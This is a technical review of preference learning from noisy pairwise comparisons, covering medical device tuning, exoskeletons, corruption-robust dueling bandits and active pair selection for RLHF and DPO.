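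The participants' answers were still informative. For one arrangement of electrodes, the strongest flashes estimated from the pooled answers were at 19 Hz, within the 14–22 Hz range found in earlier work. For the other two, the optimal frequencies in the two studies were within 3 Hz of each other, and the best phase was 0° or 30° in both. A physical model of the head also predicted the strongest current at the retina at 0°. The second study wasn't fully independent, because Lorenz and colleagues used the first to set its priors. Pooling about 200 duels also averages out many individual errors, so these results don't show how reliable a search is for one person after 20 duels.

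People may also disagree with a physical measurement for good reasons. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on two patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. A motorised handle measured forearm stiffness at 12 stimulation settings, eight of which were chosen by an algorithm to find the frequency that reduced stiffness most. After each new setting, the patient said whether they preferred it to the previous one, which gave 11 duels.

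Each patient's stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency tested or tolerated, 155 Hz for one and 185 Hz for the other. But the models fitted to the patients' choices peaked at 70 Hz and 89 Hz, where stimulation gave about 80% of the greatest benefit. Anyone who treated stiffness as the true utility would count many of these choices as errors. Louie and colleagues had asked the patients to consider side effects too, so a preference for a lower frequency makes sense. In the retinal study, too, disagreement with the simulated patient isn't necessarily a mistake.

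With only two patients and 11 duels each, the exact peaks are very uncertain. The way Louie and colleagues paired the settings also makes noise hard to detect, because the answers can never contradict one another if every setting is different and is compared only with the one before it. They fixed the noise level at 1 instead of estimating it, which was sensible with so little information.

*Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes a much slower version of this approach for people with spinal cord injuries. Participants used one stimulation setting at home for a whole day and compared it with the previous day's. A full day gives a fairer trial than a few minutes in a clinic, but participants have to remember how the previous day felt, and a bad night's sleep could make a good setting seem worse. The review *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares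 this way of choosing settings to trying on glasses, and warns that results can be hard to reproduce and that patients' needs change over time.

### Exoskeletons and robots

Exoskeleton studies usually test the result with more duels after the search. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, participants had 10 minutes to get used to the device before their 12 duels. After a rest, they compared their preferred assistance with a slightly altered version. This test is harder than the one Liu and colleagues used, which had random settings, because the alternative is similar to the setting the person chose. However, someone who picks the altered version hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

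Tucker and colleagues let exoskeleton wearers suggest improvements as well as choose between gaits. Unlike a single choice, a suggestion can show which direction to search in. It may also help the search recover from a wrong answer, although a wearer who misunderstands a setting could make a misleading suggestion.

Tuning a robot adds another source of noise, because the robot may behave differently each time it uses the same setting. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* describes CrashPBO, a method in which users compare trials and can also report a crash, meaning any trial they find unacceptable. The algorithm then records the crashed setting as having lost to every setting that hasn't crashed.

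In tests on synthetic functions, crash reports reduced the number of crashes by up to 63%. The method also worked on three real robots. On one of them, a small drone, three lab members each ran 15 trials to tune a backflip, starting from the same settings. They ended up with a small flip, a round flip and a fast flip. This suggests their answers guided the search towards different goals, though random errors could also have led three short searches to different results.

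Crash reports could mislead the algorithm when a good setting fails by chance. In the pendulum experiment, one starting setting failed in one search but succeeded in another. If 16 settings have succeeded and the user reports one crash, the algorithm adds 16 losses for the crashed setting, whereas an ordinary wrong answer adds only one. The algorithm would need strong evidence from later trials to overcome a single unlucky crash, and it is unlikely to try that setting again.

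Users could repeat a trial when they weren't sure. On a small balancing robot, each of two 20-trial searches produced only 15 decisions, because the user sometimes needed to see the best setting again. Repeating trials reduces errors from forgetting, but here it used up a quarter of the trials. The CrashPBO paper reports that users gave consistent feedback but doesn't give a consistency rate, and it leaves the effect of more variable answers to future work.

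### When a person can't decide

How an experimenter handles undecided answers affects how much noise reaches the learner. The studies with real users do this in several ways:

| Study | If the person can't decide | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | They pick at random | A guess looks like a real preference |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer counts as one vote for each option | The two estimates move closer together or stay close |
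| *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* | They can repeat the trial | The answer may improve, but the search takes longer |
| Ou and colleagues | The experimenters discard the answer | No false evidence, but no information from the question |

The last row comes from *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which Ou, Mayer and colleagues wrote in 2022 and published in 2026. They had 360 people tune text summaries or photo colours with one of six interfaces, including ratings, duels and rankings. All six let users answer "I don't know". In the preference-based interfaces, Ou and colleagues discarded ties and "I don't know" answers because their optimiser couldn't represent a tie, and replacing one with a random choice would have added noise.

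They also kept data from only 360 of the 635 people they recruited. Among other checks, they excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds on a summary or one second on a photo. Excluding these people is a reasonable way to improve the data, but an optimiser in everyday use would also receive answers from hurried users.

Ou and colleagues recommend an interface in which users rank several options and show how far apart they are, mainly because the optimiser's estimates of utility were higher with it. Those estimates have no fixed scale, so comparing them across interfaces is weak evidence. Users were not significantly more satisfied with this interface than with duels, and duels were quicker to answer.

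A learner can also accept "about equal" as an answer. Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues did this in *Beyond Scalar Objectives* (2026) with a microscope that selects where to measure next. An expert compares two measurements and can call them equal. In the model, "equal" means that their utilities differ by less than a set amount.

In a test on a thin film whose correct ranking was known, forced choices gave a rank correlation of about 0.1 between the learned utilities and the correct values. Allowing ties raised it to about 0.8. Without ties, the algorithm had to treat one uninformative measurement as better than another, so it kept measuring places with weak, noisy signals. The answers followed a quantity that the researchers could calculate, so the test is closer to one with a simulated user than to one with free human judgement.

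Bulanadi and colleagues then used an expert's judgement on other materials. In one material, the expert was looking for a particular kind of boundary and called 56% of the pairs equal. In another, where the feature of interest varied continuously, the expert called 18% equal. If the expert had been forced to choose, over half the answers for the first material would have been close to coin flips. That amount of noise lies between the level at which the retinal-implant search worked well in simulation and the level at which it failed, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

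### Measuring a real person's consistency

Repeated duels can separate inconsistent answers from a utility function that the experimenter didn't expect. The experimenter shows the same pair twice, some time apart, and swaps the positions so that a bias towards one side shows up as a disagreement. As with the phone plans, if errors are independent, the share of repeated duels with different answers, D, gives the error rate e:

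e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

| Repeated duels with different answers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 18% | 10% |
| 32% | 20% |
| 42% | 30% |
| 48% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

Repeats easily separate a reliable person from a noisy one, but barely separate a very noisy person from one who is guessing. The formula also underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. If a person always answers half the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, their error rate is 25% and 25% of their repeated answers disagree, but the formula gives an error rate of 15%. It is therefore better to report easy and hard pairs separately.

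One person can rarely answer enough repeats for a precise estimate. If 42% of 20 repeated duels disagree, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 20% to 64%, a range that includes both an 11% error rate and pure guessing. Pooling participants helps. Six repeats from each of the 17 people in the retinal study would give 102 repeated duels. Guessing would produce disagreement in about 50% of them, give or take 10 points, while a 20% error rate would produce it in about 32%. Six extra questions per person could have shown whether the participants were mostly guessing or had consistent preferences that the simulated patient didn't share.

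Most of the evidence from repeated duels comes from studies outside optimisation, such as the kidney-allocation and phone-plan experiments. Ou and colleagues note that psychologists also repeat questions to check whether ratings are consistent. Repeating a question doesn't reveal an error that a person makes both times, which is more likely if they remember their first answer.

To test whether the learner's model can predict a person's choices, the experimenter holds out some duels when fitting it and counts how many of those choices the model predicts correctly. Granley and colleagues chose their kernel this way, fitting the model to 50 duels from a simulated patient and predicting another 550. A real person can't answer that many, so experimenters usually ask a few new questions after the search instead, as in the exoskeleton studies.

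A low score on held-out duels could be the fault of the model or the person. If the model identifies the better option with probability a, and the person errs with probability e, independently of the model, then

share predicted correctly = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 90% of the time would predict 74% of the choices of someone with a 20% error rate. A perfect model would also predict 74% of the choices of someone with a 26% error rate. Repeating duels can distinguish these cases if the pairs are of similar difficulty. If 32% of the repeated answers disagree, the person's error rate is about 20%, so a model that predicts 74% of their choices must be wrong about 10% of the pairs. Schoinas and colleagues report evaluation duels but no repeats, so their results can't separate the model's errors from the person's in this way.

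## Errors the noise model does not expect

Random errors tend to cancel out over many duels, but errors that consistently favour the same option add up. Suppose a person slightly prefers sound B to sound A and normally chooses it 60% of the time, but in 30% of duels they stop listening properly and pick whichever sound came first. If the algorithm always plays A first, A wins 58% of the time. The table compares how often a majority vote wrongly picks A for this person and for someone who makes only the independent errors.

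| Duels | Independent errors only | Also favours the first sound |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 2% | 95% |
| 1,001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Playing the sounds in random order turns this bias into ordinary noise, but it doesn't help if the person misjudges the same sound every time.

### Total corruption and its unavoidable cost

Corruption covers errors that follow no assumed probability law. A malicious user may corrupt answers on purpose, and an honest user may do so through a habit that the learner's model omits. Researchers limit only C, the total corruption over T rounds. In the simplest version, C is the number of answers flipped after the ordinary noise is applied.

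Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, put the corruption in the person's perception of utility instead. In round t, the person chooses A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = g( u(A) − u(B) + c_t )

where g is the link function and c_t can depend on the options shown and on everything that happened before. C is then the sum of the sizes of all the c_t. Because people often learn what they like as they go, Cheng and colleagues require the errors to fade. The size of c_t can be at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1, so C grows roughly like T^ρ. The fading can be slow. If ρ is 0.75, the limit at the 24th duel is still 45% of the limit at the first.

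They prove that in the worst case, any learner that adjusts d settings has

cumulative regret ≥ constant × d × max(√T, C)

even if it knows ρ in advance. The √T part comes from ordinary noise and remains when C is zero.

A simplified version of their argument shows where C comes from. Suppose a person adjusts the treble by an amount a between −b and b, and their utility is θa − a²/2. The best setting is θ, which is either b or −b, so the learner only has to find out whether the person wants more treble or less. In a duel between a and a′, the difference in utility is

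θ(a − a′) − (a² − a′²)/2

If the person's error is −θ(a − a′), it cancels the first term. The answers then follow the same probabilities whether θ is b or −b, so the learner cannot tell which it is, however many duels it runs. No strategy does better on average than leaving the treble at zero in both options, which loses b² in utility per duel. The errors never need to exceed 2b², so the regret is half the total corruption allowed.

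The errors can be very small. If b is 0.2 and the noise level is 1, they change a win probability by at most two percentage points. Ordinary noise alone would hide such a faint preference over 100 duels, but systematic errors still hide it after a million. Knowing how much corruption to expect doesn't help, because the learner still can't tell which direction the errors shift the results. It also doesn't help if the limit on the errors shrinks over time, because the errors can stay within the last round's limit from the start.

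The bound is safer to use for comparing how its terms grow than for calculating how many corrupted answers people can safely give. It leaves out its constants, which may differ between the two terms, and Cheng and colleagues measure C in units of utility, not in answers. For 100 duels, √T is 10, but ten corrupted answers may still be too many. With four times as many duels, the √T term doubles, so the regret it adds per duel halves. If a fixed share of answers is corrupted, C grows fourfold, so the regret it adds per duel stays the same.

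Counting duels directly avoids the unknown constants. If B beats A in 60 of 100 duels, flipping 11 of B's wins puts A ahead. If each answer instead had an independent 11% chance of being flipped, B would still win about 58 duels on average. Counting also helps explain the √T term. In 100 duels between equally good options, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 5, or half of √100, so a few corrupted answers do no more harm than ordinary chance variation.

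### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

Three algorithms handle corruption differently. Cheng and colleagues' RoSMID takes smaller steps, and Saha and Gaillard's Versatile-DB uses bandit methods built for shifting rewards. RCDB, introduced in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), gives some answers less weight. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. As before, Δ_i is the gap by which the best option beats option i, and m is the smallest slope of the link function.

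| Algorithm | Assumptions | Must it know the corruption level? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSMID | Continuous settings, one smooth peak | Yes, for this bound | d · max(√T, T^ρ) |
| Versatile-DB | K fixed options, one of which beats all the others | No | Sum of log T/Δ_i, plus C |
| RCDB | Utility is linear in d known features | Yes, or a guess at its maximum | (d√T + dC)/m |

RoSMID compares the current setting with one a short distance away in a random direction. It uses the answer to estimate which way utility rises, then moves slightly that way by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A low rate limits the harm from a wrong answer but also slows progress from correct ones. If ρ is known, a rate proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ) achieves the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors.

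If ρ is unknown, someone has to choose how much systematic error to guard against. Cheng and colleagues set the rate proportional to T^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 1. At α = 0.5, the average regret per duel still falls towards zero as long as ρ is below 0.75. Raising α to 0.75 extends this limit to 0.875, but some problems then have regret of order T^0.75 even without systematic errors. Over 100,000 duels, √T is 316 and T^0.75 is about 5,600. Yue and Joachims's older dueling-bandit gradient descent has a similar trade-off and works with a wider range of utility functions.

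In simulations with five settings and 100,000 duels, RoSMID's regret grew no faster than predicted. When the algorithms were not given ρ, RoSMID did best, and Sparring, a method with no theoretical guarantee, did about as well. Each result is an average of only five runs. The tests support the predicted growth rates, but each search was about 4,000 times as long as a hearing-aid session.

Versatile-DB does not require an estimate of how much corruption to expect. Its bound includes the term 2C, where C is the sum of the changes to the best option's results against every rival. The bound for an earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues includes K²C/Δ_min, where K is the number of options and Δ_min is the smallest gap. With ten options and a smallest gap of 0.1, each unit of corruption adds about 1,000 to the earlier bound, ignoring constant factors, compared with 2 for Versatile-DB.

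Saha and Gaillard also prove a regret bound of 4√(KT) + 1 that holds even if the preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. Algorithms with good guarantees in both cases are called best-of-both-worlds algorithms. The bound for changing preferences is of little use in a short search because, with five options, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 325 duels.

In their experiments, Saha and Gaillard flipped each answer with a probability of 20% or 40%. All the algorithms did much worse, but Versatile-DB had the lowest regret. Because the flips were random, the experiment tested extra noise rather than systematic error. A 20% flip rate shrinks every preference gap to 60% of its original size, and a 40% rate shrinks it to 20%, but the best option stays the best. An adversary could hide the best option with far fewer flips by flipping only the answers that favour that option.

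Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) show in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that the approach also works for questions with more than two options. Their algorithm fills each question with copies of two options, so a four-option question might show A, A, B and B. In their model of how people choose, the copies make preferences look weaker. If A beats B 60% of the time in a two-option question, A wins only 57% of these four-option questions. The guarantee carries over with at most twice the regret, but the learner never tries more than two different options at once. To find the Borda winner, they propose a different algorithm that starts by assuming fixed preferences and switches permanently to a more cautious method if the results vary more than chance would explain.

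RCDB limits how much any single answer can affect the estimate. Before each duel, it calculates the uncertainty in its estimate of the utility difference between the two options. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the answer gets full weight. Otherwise, the weight is the threshold divided by the uncertainty, so an answer whose uncertainty is four times the threshold gets a quarter of the full weight. The threshold is lower when the assumed level of corruption is higher.

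RCDB gives less weight to the duels where a lie could do the most damage, which are also the ones where a true answer would be most informative. The weights don't depend on the answers, so RCDB doesn't identify which answers are lies. Di and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on RCDB's regret by more than logarithmic factors. On synthetic data with several kinds of deliberate flips, RCDB did better than existing dueling-bandit algorithms.

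If C is unknown, the user of RCDB has to set a limit on it. The guarantee holds if C is within the limit, but regret may grow in proportion to T if C exceeds it. A limit of √T doesn't change the order of the regret, but the share of flipped answers it allows falls as T grows, from 10% in 100 duels to 1% in 10,000. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when an adversary sees each pair before deciding whether to flip the answer.

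Di and colleagues also have a version for the logistic model that removes the factor 1/m from the √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because an adversary can wait for a pair on the flat part of the curve, where the better option would almost always win, and corrupt that choice. The bound therefore allows much more damage from errors on easy pairs.

Some answers arrive late, for example when a hearing-aid wearer tries two settings for a day before choosing. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* extends the weighting to this case. When few answers have arrived, each one has more influence, so a corrupted answer can do more harm. Even so, delay only adds a separate term to the regret bound, alongside the terms for learning and corruption. The method sets its threshold using estimates of the total delay and total corruption.

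### Adaptive questions and a wrong model

The Bayesian learners from earlier sections assume a noise level but have no corruption budget. If the only mistake is in that level, they become overconfident when it is too low and learn slowly when it is too high, but the answers still favour the better option on average. Systematic errors are harder to handle. In the example with two sounds, 100 duels give A a lead of about 16 votes. A learner that assumes a 10% error rate would wrongly put the odds that A is better at more than a quadrillion to one. With an assumed error rate of 40%, it would still be 99.8% sure, so assuming more noise delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it.

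The learner's choice of questions can increase the error caused by a wrong model. Suppose the true curve is y = x² between 0 and 1, but the learner's model is a straight line. The most informative places to measure a line are its ends, so an adaptive learner measures at 0 and 1 and fits y = x. Measurements spread evenly would give y = x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error one-sixth as large. More measurements at the ends won't reduce the error, and the learner doesn't measure in the middle because its model already makes a confident prediction there.

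Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) call this active learning bias in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 questions each. Adaptive questions reduced prediction error faster than random ones when the learner assumed the right kind of curve, but led to worse predictions than random ones when it fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve. The bias was larger when the truth was further from anything the model could represent.

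In a test with choices, simulated people decided whether to accept a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight outcomes by their true probabilities. When the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people weight probabilities unevenly, the adaptive learner again predicted choices less well than one that asked random questions.

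Assuming more noise reduced the bias in both settings. In the straight-line test, raising the assumed noise tenfold eliminated it. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues repeated the test using the questions chosen by the model that assumed less noise, and the bias fell by almost as much. The benefit therefore came from the model's wider predictions, not from better questions. Part of the benefit probably comes from the way they scored predictions, since a wrong prediction loses fewer points if it is less certain. With the same questions and a weak prior, assuming more noise would hardly change the fitted line.

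Sloman and colleagues recommend checking the model's fit, using a more flexible model such as a Gaussian process, and adding some exploratory questions. They acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions a learner can draw from limited data. In a preference search, the damage may also be smaller than in these tests, because the learner only needs to be right about the best options. But it could still wrongly rule out a whole region early on and never test it again. Including a few random pairs would offer some protection against that.

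### Learning the noise as well as the utilities

If only the assumed shape of the noise is wrong, a learner can estimate that shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps a single utility for each option but learns the link function from the answers, assuming only that a larger difference in utility never makes the better option less likely to win. The method sorts the pairs by estimated difference in utility and fits a curve that never falls, averaging neighbouring win rates wherever the observed rates drop. For example, win rates of 55%, 70%, 60% and 90% in four equally large groups of duels would become 55%, 65%, 65% and 90%.

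In simulations, *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares an estimator that doesn't assume a noise distribution with one that assumes standard logistic noise. The logistic estimator usually had less bias when the noise was in fact standard logistic. When it wasn't, the logistic estimator's estimate of one option's strength was biased by more than 0.16, while the flexible estimator's bias was close to zero.

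Other methods assume a little more about the noise. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses choices between lotteries to estimate a person's utility function and the size of their errors together. It lets the utility function take many shapes but describes the errors with a single parameter, which makes the estimation a convex problem.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) ranks options without estimating the noise. For a given difference in utility, it derives a minimum win rate for the better option that holds across a broad class of noise distributions, including the Gaussian, logistic and Gumbel. Accurate enough estimates of the win rates are then sufficient for the ranking. Lapses fall outside this class of noise because they happen however large the difference in utility is.

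All these methods need answers across a range of utility differences. With 24 duels, different kernel and noise settings can already fit the same answers, and a flexible link function would add more ways to fit them. The methods also assume that errors are independent of each other and depend only on the options' utilities, so a learned link function would not reveal that someone favours the first sound they hear. To detect this bias, the model needs a term for presentation order, and the algorithm has to vary the order.

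### When preferences change during the search

A change of mind can look like corruption. Suppose a hearing-aid wearer's taste changes after 12 of 24 duels, and the new taste reverses the right answer for half of the earlier pairs. About six of the earlier answers are now wrong by the new taste, and they all point towards the old favourite. That is already more than √24 (about 5). In a longer session with a change halfway through, the number of misleading answers would grow in proportion to T, and the guarantees above would soon become useless.

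The gradual fading in Cheng and colleagues' model suits someone who is discovering a fixed preference, not someone whose preference changes. Guarantees for arbitrary preferences can also miss such a change, because they usually compare the learner with the best single option over the whole session. If a person picks A over B 90% of the time in the first 50 duels and 10% of the time in the next 50, the two options tie overall. A learner that shows only A has no regret by this measure, although the person clearly prefers B in the second half. Akash and colleagues' guarantee allows preferences to change, but it requires the same option to be the Condorcet winner in every round.

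One remedy is to give old answers less weight. If each answer loses 10% of its weight with every later duel, all the past answers together never count for more than ten new ones. The learner can then follow a change in taste, but it also discounts useful evidence from someone whose taste is stable, which is a serious drawback with only 24 duels.

Ou and colleagues also point out that people may change their objective partway through, while preferential Bayesian optimisation assumes a fixed one. They look for a remedy in the interface, where their optimiser always showed the current best option again alongside new ones, giving people repeated chances to reject an old favourite. A single rejection may still be an ordinary mistake, so it isn't enough to establish that the person's taste has changed.

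### People with several aims

Someone who cares about several things may have stable aims and still answer inconsistently, because they have to resolve each conflict somehow. Flanigan and Si simulated people who judged candidates on five features and, when conflicted or indifferent, chose in one of three ways. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model and kept asking questions until its estimates stabilised.

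| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| They flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| They used the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| They picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical difference in utility between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible difference. For ordinary decisions, the learned rule was nearly as good as the true one, but its estimates of what people cared about were less accurate. When people chose by their most important feature, the estimates overstated that feature's importance in 38 of 40 runs. When people favoured similar candidates, the weights shifted towards those people's own features in 35 of 40.

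Flanigan and Si's remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. In one test with a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03% when the learner used these answers. It was 1.2% with forced choices, even though the simulated people in that comparison answered exactly as the learner expected. Discarding the undecided answers, as Ou and colleagues did, gave a loss of 1.8%. The discarded questions aren't a random sample, so the remaining answers can misrepresent the person's priorities however many there are. Letting people say whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference.

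Flanigan and Si modelled the noise distribution as a mixture of Gaussians. The learner that used undecided answers learned just as fast when it had to infer this distribution as when it was given it, but having to infer it slowed the learner that used forced choices. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, whereas real people might answer "undecided" to avoid thinking. The advantage of using undecided answers might also shrink if the questions were random rather than chosen by the learner.

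Some aims don't show up in single comparisons. Suppose a person has to divide two benefits between a relative and a stranger. They mostly want each to get one, but care slightly more about their relative. When they consider one benefit alone, equality gives them no reason to choose either person, because the fair answer depends on who gets the other benefit. Their answers therefore show only the slight preference for the relative, and the learner gives the relative both benefits. In Flanigan and Si's version of this example, with 90% of the weight on equality, the regret is 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the worst possible rule.

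More duels of the same kind can't fix this, because someone who didn't care about equality would give the same answers. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their aims first, then using those aims to interpret their choices. Even then, single comparisons can't show how much weight an aim like equality should get. The person would have to compare complete outcomes, such as one benefit each against two for the relative.

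## Noisy comparisons in the training of language models

Companies that build chatbots also learn people's preferences from comparisons, but they can collect hundreds of thousands of answers instead of 24. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these answers to train a language model to write responses people like. With so many answers, independent errors partly average out. But training also pushes the model towards whatever responses score highly under the learned preferences, including any that score highly by mistake.

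### From compared answers to a trained model

A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to a prompt x, and an annotator picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y), which serves as the utility function. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model with the noise level set to 1, so the annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function.

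Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. This loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the winner 2 above the loser, and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 below. The labels that most contradict the model therefore have the strongest effect on it, and many of those may be mistakes.

The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy because it determines how to respond to each prompt. The policy maximises

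average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and one has a reward 1 higher. With β = 0.5, the policy gives that answer 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1, almost always. A small β therefore also makes the policy commit more strongly to mistakes in the reward.

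In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The ideal policy depends on the reward, so the reward can be worked out from the policy. For a given answer, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out in comparisons. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and uses that loss to train the language model.

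### What differs from tuning a device

A preference dataset combines the answers of many annotators, whereas a hearing-aid search serves one person. Each pair in the dataset often has only one label, so the learner can't distinguish a lapse of attention from a real difference in taste.

The set of possible answers is also far too large to search. An algorithm can only choose among a few candidates written by a language model, and what it learns has to carry over to new prompts.

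Finally, companies gather most labels in batches, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair would leave most annotators idle. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use experimental design to choose a whole batch at once. They select pairs that differ in ways the earlier comparisons have not covered, so people can answer in parallel without repeating one another's work.

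### Choosing pairs by Bayesian uncertainty

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, bring the question selection of preferential Bayesian optimisation into RLHF. A Gaussian process would be too slow for this many comparisons, so they keep the neural reward model and add an estimate of its uncertainty:

1. The reward model learns from the comparisons collected so far.
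2. A Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights in the network's last layer. This layer has only about 512 weights, which keeps the calculation cheap.
3. The language model writes several candidate answers to a prompt. The algorithm draws a reward for each from the posterior and takes the highest as the first option.
4. The algorithm scores each possible rival in two ways. One score favours strong answers, and the other favours answers whose chance of losing to the first option is most uncertain. The algorithm puts the two scores on the same scale and combines them, with a weight α on the first.
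5. The annotator compares the pair, and after every 200 comparisons the reward model learns from the new answers.

With α = 0, this is much like González and colleagues' rule for choosing duels.

Cercola and colleagues first compared the method with Gaussian-process preferential Bayesian optimisation on the Rosenbrock function, which has a narrow, curved valley. In two dimensions, the new method's final error was 44% lower on average. In five, it matched the Gaussian process's final error 200 duels earlier. In ten, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 duels, while the new method completed all 4,000. These results are good evidence that the method can handle long searches, but little evidence of how it would perform in a session of 24 duels.

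They then trained a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The baseline used the same procedure with random pairs.

| Comparisons | Accuracy with random pairs | Accuracy with chosen pairs, best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 |

The chosen pairs gave better results with 1,400 labels than random pairs did with 3,500, which suggests that choosing pairs can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. But the two experiments used different numbers of test questions, and the larger one ran only once. Random pairs also did slightly worse with more data, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. Still, every value of α beat the baseline in both experiments.

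Cercola and colleagues took their labels from another reward model, PairRM, instead of human annotators, and did not test the effect of adding errors to those labels. They measured only how well their reward model predicted choices, not whether the language model's answers improved.

### Which pairs are worth labelling

A larger study suggests that the usual dueling-bandit rules choose the wrong pairs for this purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) treats data collection as a contextual dueling bandit, with the prompt as the context. For each prompt, 30 language models write candidate answers, an ensemble of small networks estimates their rewards and uncertainties, and a rule picks two. A large language model then judges which is better. The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on the resulting data. The first column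 of scores averages four benchmarks, and the second comes from a benchmark for reward models.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs on both measures. It found good answers but compared them with one another, and the language model learned little from near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues introduced the last two rules, which are meant to pick answers that differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the answer that looks best in one random draw with the one that looks worst in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin.

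Low regret is the wrong goal here because nobody has to use the answers shown during data collection. A terrible answer costs no more to label than a good one, and comparing the two gives a clear training signal. Wide gaps in quality should also reduce errors by human annotators, unless the answers differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare, as with the phone plans.

With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better results after DPO than 60,000 random ones. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt. Random pairs also did much better with two alternatives to DPO, but only when the dataset was large.

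In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their algorithm matched standard RLHF using fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. It updates a 9-billion-parameter model after every 64 choices and uses uncertainty about the reward to select pairs of answers. Some of the reduction in labels comes from updating the model during collection, since the standard RLHF run they compared against took all its answers from the starting model. The choices came from a simulated user whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the learner assumed. Asghari and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, that the reduction would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels.

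Other results on active selection are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random pairs with pairs chosen by uncertainty under the same labelling budget, and argues that random selection is hard to beat. The theoretical results are more positive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method that needs close to the minimum possible number of labels when differences in reward are bounded. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a regret bound for a method that collects comparisons only on the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Together with the results for double Thompson sampling, these findings suggest that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which labels to collect.

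### A scaling study with a third of the labels changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons improve a policy, with and without noise. They took 1,000 real prompts, generated 600 answers to each with one language model, and formed 300,000 pairs. In place of human preferences, they used the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

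In the noise-free dataset, the answer with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy one, a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model decided each comparison, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. This rate is high because both answers in a pair came from the same model and were often close in quality. A pair whose rewards differed by 0.68 would have the same probability of error. The errors fell mostly on close pairs, so they should do less harm than flipping a random third of the labels.

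Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each new prompt, a reward model scored up to 8,192 answers and selected the one with the highest score. The researchers recorded the true reward of the selected answers and, for each dataset size M, found the number of candidates that gave the largest average gain.

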